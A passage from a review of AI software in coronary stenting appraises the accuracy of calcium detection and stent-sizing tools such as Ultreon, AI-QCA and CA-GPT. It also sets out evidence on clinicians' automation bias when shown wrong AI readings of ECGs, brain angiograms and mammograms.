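The program also shows an overview of the whole pullback and marks calcium on the angiogram. Shin, Sami and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Intravascular Imaging for Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* that these views mark only calcium above a threshold that the operator sets, such as 180°. A stretch without orange in the overview may therefore contain no calcium, calcium below the threshold or calcium that the software missed, and the operator has to open the cross-sections to find out which.

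### Tissues and artefacts that mislead the software

Lipid is the most important look-alike for calcium. Both are dark on OCT, but lipid has a blurred edge and calcium a sharp one, and a poor image can hide the difference. Blood that the contrast dye has not flushed away degrades the image, and the guidewire casts a shadow across part of every frame. Jessney, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Led Whole Coronary Artery OCT Analysis*, show that gas bubbles, clusters of immune cells and torn plaque each distorted the first outlines drawn by their research program, AutoOCT.

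OCT can also miss calcium deep in the vessel wall because its light does not reach that far. In very thick calcium, the light fades before it reaches the outer edge, so Fujino and colleagues could measure only the visible part. Calcium can hide the EEL behind it, which matters when the operator chooses a stent diameter.

Jessney and colleagues point out that human readers and AI systems both make some of these errors. An operator who looks at the same poor frame and agrees with the software may therefore be making the same error.

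### How accurate automated detection is

Published accuracy figures for automated calcium detection on OCT range from 0.72 to 0.98, according to the scoping review *Automatic assessment of atherosclerotic plaque features by intracoronary imaging*. Most come from research models that no hospital uses.

*Automated Artificial Intelligence Mapping of Coronary Plaque Calcification* (2025), from researchers at two Boston hospitals and the company Dyad Medical, tested a model on 50 pullbacks not used in its training. Three experienced readers had marked 1,248 calcified plaques in them, and the model identified 934 (74.8%). It identified 119 of the 144 plaques (82.6%) that at least two readers agreed on. The paper calls these figures diagnostic accuracy, but they are the share of the readers' plaques that the model found, and they don't count places where it marked calcium and the readers saw none.

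Half of the plaques had an arc below about 61°, close to the smallest arc that Ultreon shows. Many of the 314 misses may have been too small to affect treatment, although the paper does not break them down by size. The model's measurements matched the readers' about as closely as the readers' matched one another. Its correlation with the readers was 0.73 for arc and 0.44 for minimum thickness, compared with 0.61–0.79 and 0.42–0.68 between readers.

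Because this model is separate from Ultreon, its results don't directly measure how the commercial product performs. *Artificial Intelligence vs Visual Assessment of Calcified Plaque in Coronary Artery* (Katagiri, Hosoi and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative check of Ultreon. Two cardiologists measured calcium in 227 lesions from one hospital without seeing the software's readings, and a third reviewed their work. Ultreon marked calcium in 30 lesions (13.2%) where the cardiologists saw none, and it missed calcium in four (1.8%). Still, the software and the cardiologists agreed in 215 lesions (94.7%) on whether the score indicated plaque modification.

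The odds of false marks were about six times as high in patients treated for a heart attack or unstable angina as in other patients. Katagiri and colleagues suspect that the cause is lipid, which is plentiful in such lesions. Fujino and colleagues had excluded these patients when they tested the score, because clot can obscure calcium. So in an emergency, the operator has less time to check both a less reliable reading and a less tested rule for acting on it.

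Okamoto, Egami and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Automated Quantification and Visual Assessment*, similarly found that the AI gave larger calcium arcs and thicknesses than visual readings did. The two methods agreed on whether calcium was present in 83% of comparisons, and the treatment strategies based on them did not differ. Both studies suggest that the software reports too much calcium more often than too little, but the excess seldom changes the treatment if people apply the rules correctly.

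Abbott's regulatory filings add little about calcium. The version that introduced calcium detection reached the American market without new clinical testing, according to Innolitics' *OPTIS Mobile Next Imaging System, OPTIS Integrated Next Imaging System* (2021), a copy of the regulator's file. The summary for version 3.0, reproduced in Innolitics' *OPTIS Mobile Next Imaging System (1014932)* (2026), gives a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 91% for lipid but neither for calcium.

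Human readers can misread the same image, so a stricter test compares the software's readings with the tissue itself under a microscope. Jessney and colleagues did this for AutoOCT with 128 frames from arteries taken at autopsy. AutoOCT recognized one of the eight frames that showed mainly calcified plaque, and an expert cardiologist recognized four. AutoOCT's accuracy for this plaque type was still 91.4% because it was usually right about the other 120 frames, but a program that never reported calcified plaque would have scored 93.8%.

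In *Histological validation of artificial intelligence–driven automatic plaque characterization in coronary OCT*, Chu, Razzi and colleagues (2026) tested OctPlus, a commercial program from the Chinese company Pulse Medical, on pig arteries. Microscopy showed calcium in 15 of 25 sections. OctPlus marked it in two, and the most experienced of three clinicians marked it in none. Calcium was absent or made up less than 2% of the plaque in about three-quarters of all sections, so most deposits were probably too small to obstruct a stent. Neither study tested Ultreon, and neither included enough large deposits to show how well software measures the rings of calcium that matter for stenting.

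### How Ultreon changed cardiologists' judgments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Optical Coherence Tomography Software on Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Sibbald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) examines how cardiologists respond to the calcium display. Thirty interventional cardiologists planned treatment from 21 stored pullbacks, using both Ultreon 1.0 and AptiVue, Abbott's older program, which does not detect calcium or the EEL automatically. Each reviewed the full set four times on separate days, twice with each program and in random order, for a total of 2,520 assessments.

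Ten of the cardiologists had performed at most five OCT-guided procedures in the past year, ten had performed 6 to 34, and ten 35 or more. None had used Ultreon before. Abbott specialists trained them on each program and later transcribed their answers, but gave no guidance during the readings. The investigators left out poor images and complex lesions, including those longer than 38 mm. Abbott funded the study and employed two of its four authors, and the other two had received payments from the company.

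Sibbald and colleagues reported that Ultreon made the cardiologists more accurate on calcium severity, plaque modification and stent diameter. It also shortened the average assessment from 2.3 to 1.8 minutes and made their choices of stent position and length more alike. Adding up the paper's counts for the three experience groups gives these rates:

| Decision | "Accurate" with AptiVue | "Accurate" with Ultreon | Ultreon answers that differed from the reference |
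|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium severity | 51.2% | 58.3% | 526 of 1,260 |
| Preparation of the artery before stenting | 88.8% | 92.7% | 92 of 1,260 |
| Far edge of the stent | 86.1% | 88.2% | 149 of 1,260 |
| Near edge of the stent | 57.5% | 60.1% | 503 of 1,260 |
| Stent diameter | 87.5% | 92.9% | 90 of 1,260 |

The investigators counted an answer as accurate if it matched the result of applying a set of published planning rules to the AI's own measurements of the frame. The cardiologists could see many of those measurements on the screen when they used Ultreon, but had to find and measure the calcium themselves when they used AptiVue. Some improvement in accuracy with Ultreon was therefore likely whether or not the AI's measurements were correct.

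Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that they had no tissue to confirm the calcium. They defend the AI as more accurate and consistent than groups of experts, but the 2021 study they cite for this tested the model now built into OctPlus, another company's program.

### A different reading of the same data

The same counts can be read as a measure of agreement with the software, although Sibbald and colleagues do not present them that way. On that reading, the display moved cardiologists' decisions towards the software's, raising agreement by about seven percentage points on calcium severity, four on preparing the artery and five on stent diameter.

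Agreement on calcium rose most among the cardiologists with less OCT experience. It rose from 47% to 56% among those new to OCT, from 49% to 57% among occasional users and from 58% to 61% among routine users, although the differences between these gains could be due to chance. Routine users may have deferred less to the software, or they may have had less to gain from it.

The cardiologists also often departed from the software. With the orange arc and its measurements in front of them, they gave a different calcium severity from the reference in 42% of assessments. They differed on preparing the artery in only 7%, so most of the disagreements about severity probably didn't affect the treatment plan. The cardiologists don't seem to have accepted the software's readings blindly, but they may not have checked them carefully either. The investigators didn't record the reasons for the answers,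 so a cardiologist who disagreed might have recognized that a marked area was really lipid, or might have misremembered the rule for grading severity.

Without an independent reference, we cannot tell which departures from Ultreon's reading were right. Katagiri and colleagues found false calcium in about 13% of lesions. At that rate, about three of the 21 pullbacks would contain it, and the cardiologists would have made 180 readings of those three with Ultreon. Wherever the false calcium raised the severity grade, the study would have scored cardiologists as accurate if they accepted it and inaccurate if they recognized the error, so automation bias would have improved the study's results.

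When the cardiologists used AptiVue without seeing the AI's readings, routine OCT users agreed with the reference on calcium severity 58% of the time, compared with 47% for those new to OCT. This is some evidence that the reference was sound, because experience should not have brought people closer to the AI's measurements if those were mostly wrong. The software therefore probably does track real calcium, and some of the movement towards its readings was probably an improvement, though the data do not show how much of it.

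The investigators could have asked a panel to grade the pullbacks without seeing the AI's output, as Katagiri and colleagues did, to separate justified overrides from under-reliance and helpful corrections from commission errors. The repeat sessions could also help, because a cardiologist who rejects the same reading on two different days is more likely to have a reason than one who rejects it once, but the published counts combine both sessions.

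Sibbald and colleagues suggest that AI may help more in a real procedure than in their quiet offline setting, because the operator has less attention to spare. That could also make operators less likely to notice a wrong mark.

### Where cardiologists looked

An eye-tracking experiment at McMaster University in Canada, where Sibbald also works, shows how the display changes what people look at. In *Does artificial intelligence enhance physician interpretation of optical coherence tomography*, 18 cardiologists and trainees each viewed 18 still images, half in AptiVue and half in Ultreon 2.0. On the calcium images, they judged whether the arc was above or below 180°. On the others, they chose a stent size or checked a stent after placement.

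| Measure, all three tasks | AptiVue | Ultreon 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before first looking at the relevant area | 1.6 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Share of time spent looking at that area | 41% | 58% |
| Total time per image | 12.6 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Correct answers | 71% | 74% |

On the calcium images alone, total time fell from 8.7 to 6.2 seconds. The small difference in correct answers could be due to chance. The difference between experienced and inexperienced participants was much larger, with 87% and 58% correct.

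The investigators interpret the shorter times as greater efficiency, which is reasonable given that accuracy held up. But automation bias includes looking less hard for contrary evidence, and that would also shorten the times. The relevant area was the part of the screen that held all the information needed for the answer, so time spent there does not show that a participant compared the orange arc with the tissue beneath it. The eye-movement maps for stent sizing suggest that some participants did not look widely when using Ultreon. They concentrated on the key numbers, while with AptiVue they looked at more places in the images of the artery.

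Ultreon 2.0 also has a simpler layout than AptiVue, so the AI may not be responsible for the whole change. To separate efficiency from bias, the investigators would have needed to show people images with a wrong arc and record whether they still looked at the tissue. Abbott supported the study with a grant, and three of its four authors had received honoraria from the company.

### Results in patients with heavily calcified arteries

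Unlike these experiments, *TCT-161 AI-Assisted Versus Interventional Cardiologist-Guided Intravascular Imaging for PCI*, a conference abstract by Cilingiroglu, Cilingiroglu and colleagues (2025), followed patients. It covered 800 people treated for calcified narrowings. AI guided the interpretation of the IVUS or OCT images for 400 of them, and experienced cardiologists interpreted the images for the other 400. Stents expanded to more than 90% in 87% of the AI group and 77% of the cardiologist group. Within a year, 3.0% of the AI group and 5.5% of the cardiologist group needed another procedure on the same narrowing. Rates of major cardiac events did not differ significantly, at 7.0% in the AI group and 9.0% in the cardiologist group.

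The comparison is weak evidence that the AI caused the difference. The investigators used existing records instead of assigning patients at random, and the abstract does not explain why some patients received AI-guided care. If those patients were treated more recently, they may also have had better equipment or more practised operators. The abstract combines two imaging methods and does not name the software. It reports the difference in repeat procedures as statistically significant (p = 0.045), but a standard chi-square test on 12 and 22 patients gives about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The investigators may have used a different test, but the abstract does not name it.

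The abstract also does not report how often operators followed or overrode the AI's readings, or how many patients in each group had atherectomy or lithotripsy. Better stent expansion would not rule out over-reliance on the AI. If the software overestimated calcium and operators believed it, they would have modified more plaques, including some that did not need it, and their stents might have expanded better on average.

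## Choosing the length and diameter of the stent

Once the artery is ready, the operator picks a stent from a limited range of lengths and diameters, usually with diameters 0.25 or 0.5 mm apart. Most coronary software supplies a diameter and a length rather than naming a stent, and the operator uses a simple rule to convert these measurements into a stent size. A measurement error can therefore directly affect the size of the stent that is implanted.

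### The sizing rules

Clinicians usually start from the reference diameter at the far (distal) end of the narrowing, because coronary arteries taper and a stent that fits the near end could injure the far end.

With OCT or IVUS, the operator measures the average diameter of the EEL and rounds down to the nearest stent size. The EEL lies outside the plaque, so rounding down leaves a margin of safety. If too little of the EEL is visible, the operator measures the lumen instead and rounds up. The ILUMIEN IV trial of OCT guidance used both rules, according to *Optical coherence tomography- vs angiography-guided coronary stent implantation in calcified lesions*. Operators in the trial then expanded the stent until its smallest cross-section was at least 90% of that of the nearest reference segment.

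The two rules can give very different stent sizes. *External elastic lamina vs. luminal diameter measurement for determining stent diameter* (Shlofmitz, Jeremias and colleagues, 2021) shows an artery with an average lumen of 3.15 mm and an average EEL of 4.59 mm at the same point. The lumen rule gives a 3.25 mm stent and the EEL rule a 4.5 mm stent, which has almost twice the area. Cardiologists generally prefer the EEL rule. According to the review *Coronary Intravascular Imaging*, early OCT trials sized stents by the lumen and achieved smaller stent areas than IVUS did.

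An angiogram shows only the lumen, which QCA measures as about 15% narrower than IVUS does, so the rule for sizing a stent from an angiogram is to add to the measured diameter. In the FLASH trial (*Artificial Intelligence–Based Fully Automated Quantitative Coronary Angiography vs Optical Coherence Tomography–Guided PCI*, 2025), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recommended adding about 20% to the distal reference diameter and rounding down. They based this on an earlier study in which patients did best with stents 1.1 to 1.3 times the QCA reference diameter. For the same software, Moon and colleagues suggest considering a stent one size larger. An operator who applied both corrections could easily choose a stent that is too big.

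To choose the length, the operator looks for two landing zones, fairly healthy stretches where the ends of the stent can sit. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Intravascular Imaging in Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert consensus that the artery is more likely to narrow again if plaque fills over half of the vessel where the stent lands. OCT software calculates the length once the operator has picked the zones. AI-QCA picks the borders itself and tends to place the far one too early along the artery.

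### What happens when the size is wrong

A stent that is too small leaves a narrow channel or loose struts, but the operator can often enlarge it with a bigger balloon, within the limits of its design. A stent that is too large can't be made smaller, and it can tear the artery at the stent's edge (a dissection) or, rarely, burst the artery (a perforation).

A stent that is too short leaves diseased artery beyond its ends. *Artificial Intelligence for the Interventional Cardiologist*, a review of OCT software, cites a study in which patients with untreated disease at a stent edge had stent-related events about eight times as often as other patients. Some of the patients with untreated disease probably had more widespread disease to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

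Imaging alone does not prevent this error. In ILUMIEN IV, 9.5% of the patients in the OCT group still had untreated disease next to the stent. The review suggests that poor interaction between operators and the machine may be the cause, and calls for software that identifies the landing zones. If the software identified them accurately, fewer stents would be too short. But operators now choose the landing zones by scrolling through the frames, and they might scroll less if the software had already marked them.

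### A correction that was right only on average

OCT systems could measure the lumen automatically before they could find the EEL. Shlofmitz and colleagues tested whether they could estimate the EEL by multiplying the automated lumen diameter by a fixed factor.

The investigators first measured both diameters by hand and by software in 154 OCT recordings. The lumen rule gave a smaller stent than the EEL rule in 91% of cases, and the average stent diameters were 2.70 and 3.33 mm, respectively. The EEL was typically 1.25 times as wide as the lumen at the far end and 1.32 times as wide at the near end. The investigators then applied these factors to new recordings from two New York hospitals, 100 of which showed enough of the EEL at the far end.

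The correction was accurate on average but often wrong in individual arteries. The mean corrected lumen diameter was 3.34 mm and the mean measured EEL was 3.44 mm, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the stent size differed from the EEL-based choice by at least 0.25 mm in 63% of cases. (The abstract says "more than 0.25 mm", but the paper's breakdown includes differences of exactly 0.25 mm.) In 41% of cases the corrected figure led to a larger stent than the EEL did, which Shlofmitz and colleagues call potentially hazardous. About half of these stents were only 0.25 mm too large, but 19% of all cases were off by 0.5 mm or more.

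The correction factor fails because plaque thickness varies between arteries. An operator who used it would usually see sensible sizes and might come to trust it, although its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in the artery being treated. The correction is simple arithmetic, but an AI measurement with a small average error can mislead in the same way.

The EEL is also an imperfect standard. In ILUMIEN III, the trial that supplied the first recordings, the hospitals and the central laboratory often disagreed about the EEL, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Interventional Cardiologist*. Abbott later added automated EEL detection to Ultreon, which removes the need for a correction factor, but the operator still has to check that the software has outlined the right layer.

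### The FLASH trial

FLASH is the main randomized test of choosing stents from AI readings. Kim and colleagues assigned 400 patients at 13 South Korean centres to PCI guided by AI-QCA or OCT. In the AI-QCA group, the MPXA-2000 software received the angiogram automatically and returned the diameters and lesion length, and operators chose the stent by the 20% rule. In the OCT group, operators used the EEL rule, or the lumen rule if they could not see the EEL.

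The protocol strongly recommended expanding every stent with a high-pressure balloon. When operators considered an AI-QCA procedure finished, they recorded OCT images, and a central laboratory measured the result without knowing the patient's group.

| Result | AI-QCA | OCT | P value for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minimal stent area | 6.3 mm² | 6.2 mm² | 0.48 |
| Underexpanded stent | 50.8% | 54.6% | 0.48 |
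| Malapposition | 13.6% | 5.6% | 0.007 |
| Dissection | 15.6% | 12.8% | 0.42 |
| Untreated disease next to the stent | 15.1% | 13.3% | 0.61 |
| Median stent diameter | 3.25 mm | 3.0 mm | 0.025 |
| Median total stent length | 24 mm | 28 mm | 0.14 |

The FLASH investigators decided in advance to consider AI-QCA noninferior to OCT if its minimal stent area was less than 0.8 mm² smaller. They concede that this margin seems large. In ILUMIEN IV, OCT gained only 0.36 mm² over ordinary angiography, according to Li and colleagues. But FLASH would have met a much stricter margin, because its data are compatible with a shortfall of at most 0.28 mm².

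The trial had no group in which operators sized the stent by eye, so it cannot separate the software's contribution from that of the high-pressure balloon, which over 90% of patients in both groups received.

The paper is inconsistent about stent size. The text reports no significant difference between the groups in stent or balloon size, but the table gives the medians above and a largest balloon of 3.7 mm with AI-QCA and 3.6 mm with OCT (P = 0.040). If the table is right, operators who followed the software implanted somewhat larger stents, although the arteries had the same median reference diameter in both groups.

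Malapposition was more than twice as common with AI-QCA, even though larger stents should touch the wall more often. This may be because the 20% rule, like the correction factor, gave reasonable sizes on average but poor ones in some arteries. Another reason may be that OCT let operators adjust the size precisely and correct the stent after placing it, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

Sources also disagree about the importance of the malapposition. Kim and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter much, because the affected segments were wide (8.4 mm² on average) and earlier studies did not link early malapposition to later events. *Artificial Intelligence for the Interventional Cardiologist*, however, lists malapposition among the major causes of clotting in stents.

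After the OCT recording, operators gave further treatment to 33 of the 200 AI-QCA patients (16.5%), although the protocol generally discouraged it. They expanded 26 underexpanded stents and five malapposed ones, and covered two dissections with another stent. In the OCT group, two patients needed a further stent. An operator who relied on AI-QCA alone would not have had the OCT recording and would probably have left most of the problems in those 33 patients untreated. The extra treatment also makes the six-month outcomes hard to interpret. There was one death, in the AI-QCA group, and one repeat procedure in each group.

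FLASH covers fairly simple disease. It excluded narrowings in the left main artery, long-standing complete blockages, bypass grafts, branch points that needed two stents, and arteries too twisted or calcified for an OCT catheter to pass. Kim and colleagues explain that AI-QCA would be less accurate in complex lesions because a clear reference segment is hard to define there. An operator who uses the software more widely has to recognize these cases without its help.

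Medipixel and a Korean government fund paid for the trial. Four authors had received consulting fees from the company, and one of them held stock options.

### How a small error changes the stent

If the true distal reference diameter is 2.67 mm, adding 20% gives 3.20 mm, which rounds down to a 3.0 mm stent. The table shows what happens if the software reads the same artery 0.22 mm too narrow or 0.28 mm too wide. The nominal area is the area of a circle with the stent's stated diameter.

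| Software's reading | Reading plus 20% | Stent | Nominal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 mm | 2.94 mm | 2.75 mm | 5.9 mm² |
| 2.67 mm (correct) | 3.20 mm | 3.0 mm | 7.1 mm² |
| 2.95 mm | 3.54 mm | 3.5 mm | 9.6 mm² |

The low reading leads to a stent with 16% less area than intended, and the high reading leads to one with 36% more. Smaller errors can also matter near the boundary between two sizes. For example, if the hospital stocks 3.25 mm stents, a reading of 2.71 mm is enough to move the choice up a size.

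Several causes of a low reading are visible on the screen. The distal reference marker may sit on a stretch that is narrower than the artery just beyond it, or the outline may run inside the edge of the dye. The software may also have picked a frame from before the dye reached the far end, which the operator can check by playing the video. A reading may be too high because the marker sits where the artery widens at a side branch, or because the outline bulges to take in part of a crossing vessel. The operator has to look at the marker and the outline because 2.45 mm and 2.95 mm are both believable diameters for a coronary artery.

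An error of scale is harder to spot. If the software's conversion from pixels to millimetres is 10% too high, a diameter of 2.67 mm is reported as about 2.94 mm, even though the outline still follows the artery. The operator can check the scale by comparing the artery with the guiding catheter on the same image, since a common 6 French catheter is 2 mm wide. Mild disease at the far border may not show on the angiogram, and the operator would need OCT or IVUS to find it. An operator who misses errors like these has not necessarily shown automation bias.

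The final balloon does not always correct a stent that is too small. FLASH also limited the balloon's diameter to 20% more than the diameters AI-QCA had measured. A low reading would therefore lead the operator to choose a small stent and then a small balloon to expand it. The angiogram might look satisfactory, and only a measurement from inside the artery would show the problem.

### What FLASH leaves open about reliance

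The FLASH protocol required operators to follow the software's numbers, so the trial tests the results of following them but not whether operators would notice a wrong one. Its main article does not report how often operators chose the size the rule gave, how often they corrected the outline, or why they departed from either. The median sizes cannot show how often operators departed from the rule, because one operator's larger choice and another's smaller one would cancel out.

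The investigators could learn more from data they probably already have. Every patient in the AI-QCA group had an OCT recording after stenting, which shows the reference segment just beyond the stent. Comparing that recording with the software's first reading would identify the patients in whom AI-QCA was badly wrong. The stent each of them received would then show whether the operator had followed the reading or overridden it. The analysis would have to allow for the usual difference between OCT and QCA diameters.

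The reader study of Ultreon does not answer this either, because the software's own measurements supplied the reference answer for stent diameter.

### Software that recommends a device

Some systems also help choose the device. The AVVIGO+ program for IVUS outlines the lumen and the vessel, and its developers compared balloon sizes based on its outlines with those based on experts' outlines. Shin and colleagues report that the sizes matched in 92.4% of cases when the choice took both lumen and vessel diameters into account. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* gives a figure of 70.6% when only the vessel diameter was used. Agreement therefore depends heavily on the sizing rule. Li and colleagues add that AI programs for imaging inside the artery tend to measure vessels and stents as smaller than experts do.

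*Introduction and validation of OSCAR* describes software that directly suggests a stent size for the iliac arteries in the pelvis. It detected the narrowing in 84.6% of cases from 149 patients. Its developers first trained it on coronary images, so a coronary version seems feasible. However, the iliac arteries are much larger, so these results are weak evidence of how well a coronary version would work.

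CA-GPT comes closest to a full planning system for coronary stents. It runs on an OCT console from the Chinese company Vivolight. One set of programs measures the images, and a language model then looks up guidelines and more than 100,000 annotated procedures before recommending how to prepare the artery and which stent to use. *COMPARE* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on stored cases from 96 patients at a hospital in Xi'an and compared its advice with that of ChatGPT-5 and four junior physicians with one to five years' experience of PCI.

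| Agreement with the procedure record | CA-GPT | ChatGPT-5 | Junior physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of device to prepare the artery | 73.6% | 37.5% | 61.1% |
| Stent diameter, within 0.5 mm | 90.3% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| Stent length, within 5 mm | 80.6% | 54.2% | 52.8% |

CA-GPT chose stent diameter and length better than the junior physicians did. The difference in how well they planned artery preparation could be due to chance. The paper reports 160 lesions, but its percentages fit 72 lesions assessed before stenting and 88 afterwards, so the sizing results are probably based on the 72.

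The comparison with ChatGPT-5 was uneven because CA-GPT analysed the OCT images itself, while ChatGPT-5 received measurements that people had extracted and had to answer in under 40 words. Fang and colleagues also suggest that errors in translating Chinese medical terms may have lowered ChatGPT-5's score.

The tolerance for a correct diameter was very wide. If the senior operator had implanted a 3.0 mm stent, any recommendation from 2.5 to 3.5 mm counted as agreement. Both wrong stents in the worked example above would have fallen within this tolerance.

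The reference standard is a more fundamental problem, because Fang and colleagues scored each recommendation against what senior operators had done, which was not necessarily best for the patient. The stents in these procedures reached an average expansion of 70%, and the study classed 80% or less as underexpanded. A system that copied the operators perfectly would also have copied any sizing decisions that contributed to the underexpansion.

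In the paper's example case, CA-GPT advised more balloon treatment for an underexpanded stent, and Fang and colleagues write that the operator "accordingly" treated it again. If senior operators could see CA-GPT's advice during some procedures, the agreement would partly measure how far they followed it. The analysis was retrospective, however, so the wording may be loose. Fang and colleagues describe this case as perfect agreement, although CA-GPT suggested stents 27 mm long and the operator implanted one of 38 mm and one of 23 mm. Four of the paper's authors work at the institute that developed the model.

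None of the junior physicians saw CA-GPT's advice, so the study does not show whether it would have improved their choices or whether they would have caught its mistakes. CA-GPT is meant to help these physicians, but they may be the least able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A survey reported in EMJ's *EuroPCR 2026* gives some reason for concern. Researchers asked 43 clinicians how confident they were in OCT-guided decisions before and after seeing examples of hypothetical AI support. Confidence rose most among those with little OCT experience, and afterwards it did not differ significantly from that of experienced users. The survey did not test whether their decisions became more accurate.

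### Trials from 2026

The large trials of stent guidance reported in 2026 compared imaging methods and did not compare operators with and without AI. IVUS-CHIP randomized 2,020 patients with complex disease to PCI guided by IVUS or by angiography, and OPTIMAL compared the same methods in the left main artery. According to ACC's *IVUS-CHIP and OPTIMAL* (2026), neither trial showed that IVUS was superior. Orahovats (2026) reports in *CCTA-guided PCI noninferior to IVUS-guided PCI for target-vessel failure* that, in the P4 trial, planning PCI from a CT scan of the heart was noninferior to IVUS guidance on later failure of the treated artery.

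Marchetta and colleagues (October 2026) cite FLASH as the randomized evidence for AI sizing and add that no system that recommends a whole plan has yet improved patients' outcomes. The IVUS results suggest that such an improvement will be hard to show, because even a direct view of the vessel wall made no clear difference in those two trials. For the same reason, a trial that counts only deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures could easily miss the harm caused when operators follow a few wrong sizes. To detect that harm, investigators would have to record each AI reading, the stent the operator chose and an independent measurement of the artery.

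## What clinicians do when the software gives a wrong answer

No published experiment appears to have shown cardiologists wrong AI readings of angiograms or coronary CT scans and recorded whether they caught the errors. None is known for OCT or IVUS either, although one could more easily have been missed there. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses. None of the nine studies on which the review mainly relies involved coronary arteries.

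Coronary researchers have tested people and software together, but with the software's ordinary output. In *Human AI Teaming for Coronary CT Angiography Assessment*, readers checked the AI's results against the CT scan, and the outcome differed from a standard reading in one case, by one severity category. When a program is accurate, readers have almost no errors to catch, so a result like this can't show how carefully they checked.

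The best substitutes each resemble coronary work in one respect. Electrocardiogram experiments involve heart patients and, in one case, the decision to open an artery. Brain angiogram experiments use images of vessels marked by the software. In pathology experiments, clinicians estimate a percentage and compare it with a cutoff, much as operators do with diameter stenosis.

### Wrong diagnoses printed on electrocardiograms

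Nearly all modern electrocardiograph machines print a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues, built on several small experiments in which some suggestions were wrong. In one of these, Tsai and colleagues (2003) found that wrong suggestions significantly influenced 30 residents who read 23 tracings.

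The newer experiment, at the University Hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, tested 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from specialties such as haematology and oncology. Each fellow read the same 100 tracings three times, about four weeks apart: without a suggestion, with one suggestion, and with four suggestions of which one was right. The investigators made half of the single suggestions wrong. The fellows could confirm a suggestion or write their own diagnosis, with no time limit.

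Cardiology fellows accepted 89.6% of correct single suggestions and 30.7% of wrong ones, while the other fellows accepted 87.5% and 42.3%. The difference between the groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance. Some fellows would have made the same mistake without the suggestion, so the suggestions did not cause all of these errors.

Clinicians who reject a wrong suggestion can still get the diagnosis wrong. *Automation bias in medicine*, a 2018 paper that apparently analyzes the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the others. The abstract does not make clear whether these are relative or percentage-point drops.

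Another experiment showed that a wrong computer reading can change treatment without changing how clinicians interpret the test. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine each read one ECG after a short case description and then chose a treatment. Some copies carried a false computer report of acute ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), and the others carried no report. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of the residents with the false report recommended revascularization (a stent or bypass surgery), compared with 10% of those without it. The gap remained among residents who had diagnosed ischemia themselves, with 54% recommending revascularization if they had the false report and 25% if they did not.

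This experiment is the closest of those described here to a coronary procedure, because it ended in a decision about opening an artery. It used trainees and a single tracing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also suggests that researchers could miss automation bias in coronary work if they only asked operators how narrow an artery is. An operator might record a 65% narrowing, seemingly uninfluenced by the software's 75%, and still be more willing to place a stent.

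Physicians also leave wrong readings uncorrected with real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care in whom the software had reported one of these rhythm disorders. The report was false in 89 patients. Physicians left 36 of these false reports (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately. That 40% is close to the 42% that the non-cardiologists accepted in Brno. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the artificial setting does not fully explain the experimental results.

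### False marks and wrong categories on images

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 brain MR angiograms. Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without. In ten of the scans, the program had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. Most of these false marks were on a loop in a vessel or a harmless widening where a branch begins.

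The marks were real mistakes that the investigators had picked out of routine practice. Before the experiment, the radiologists saw five correct detections meant to build trust. They were also told to look at the program's marks before the plain images.

The best-known experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions used mammograms. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

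Both studies grouped their readers by experience. The mammogram figures in the table come from Sánchez, and the brain scan figures cover only places where the program had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Result | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: right category after a right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms: right category after a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
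| Brain scans: "certainly no aneurysm" without the program | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Brain scans: "certainly no aneurysm" with the false mark | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically classified two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm, because right suggestions probably helped them with the other mammograms. A more useful comparison would be with how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions, which neither percentage measures.

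False marks on brain scans had no measurable effect on the very experienced readers as a group. In the other experiment, wrong BI-RADS categories reduced very experienced readers' accuracy by almost half. The brain study had only three readers at each experience level, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

But the tasks also differ in how easily a reader can check the answer. A radiologist can follow a suspicious bulge through neighbouring slices, or rotate a three-dimensional view, and see that it is a loop. A BI-RADS category is a judgment, and looking at the image again doesn't settle which of two adjacent categories a finding belongs in. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, but calls this a hypothesis.

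Coronary software makes both kinds of error. An outline that extends into a side branch is like the false aneurysm, because the operator can see the mistake. A reading of 72% when the true stenosis is 62% is more like the wrong category, because the mistake is harder to see.

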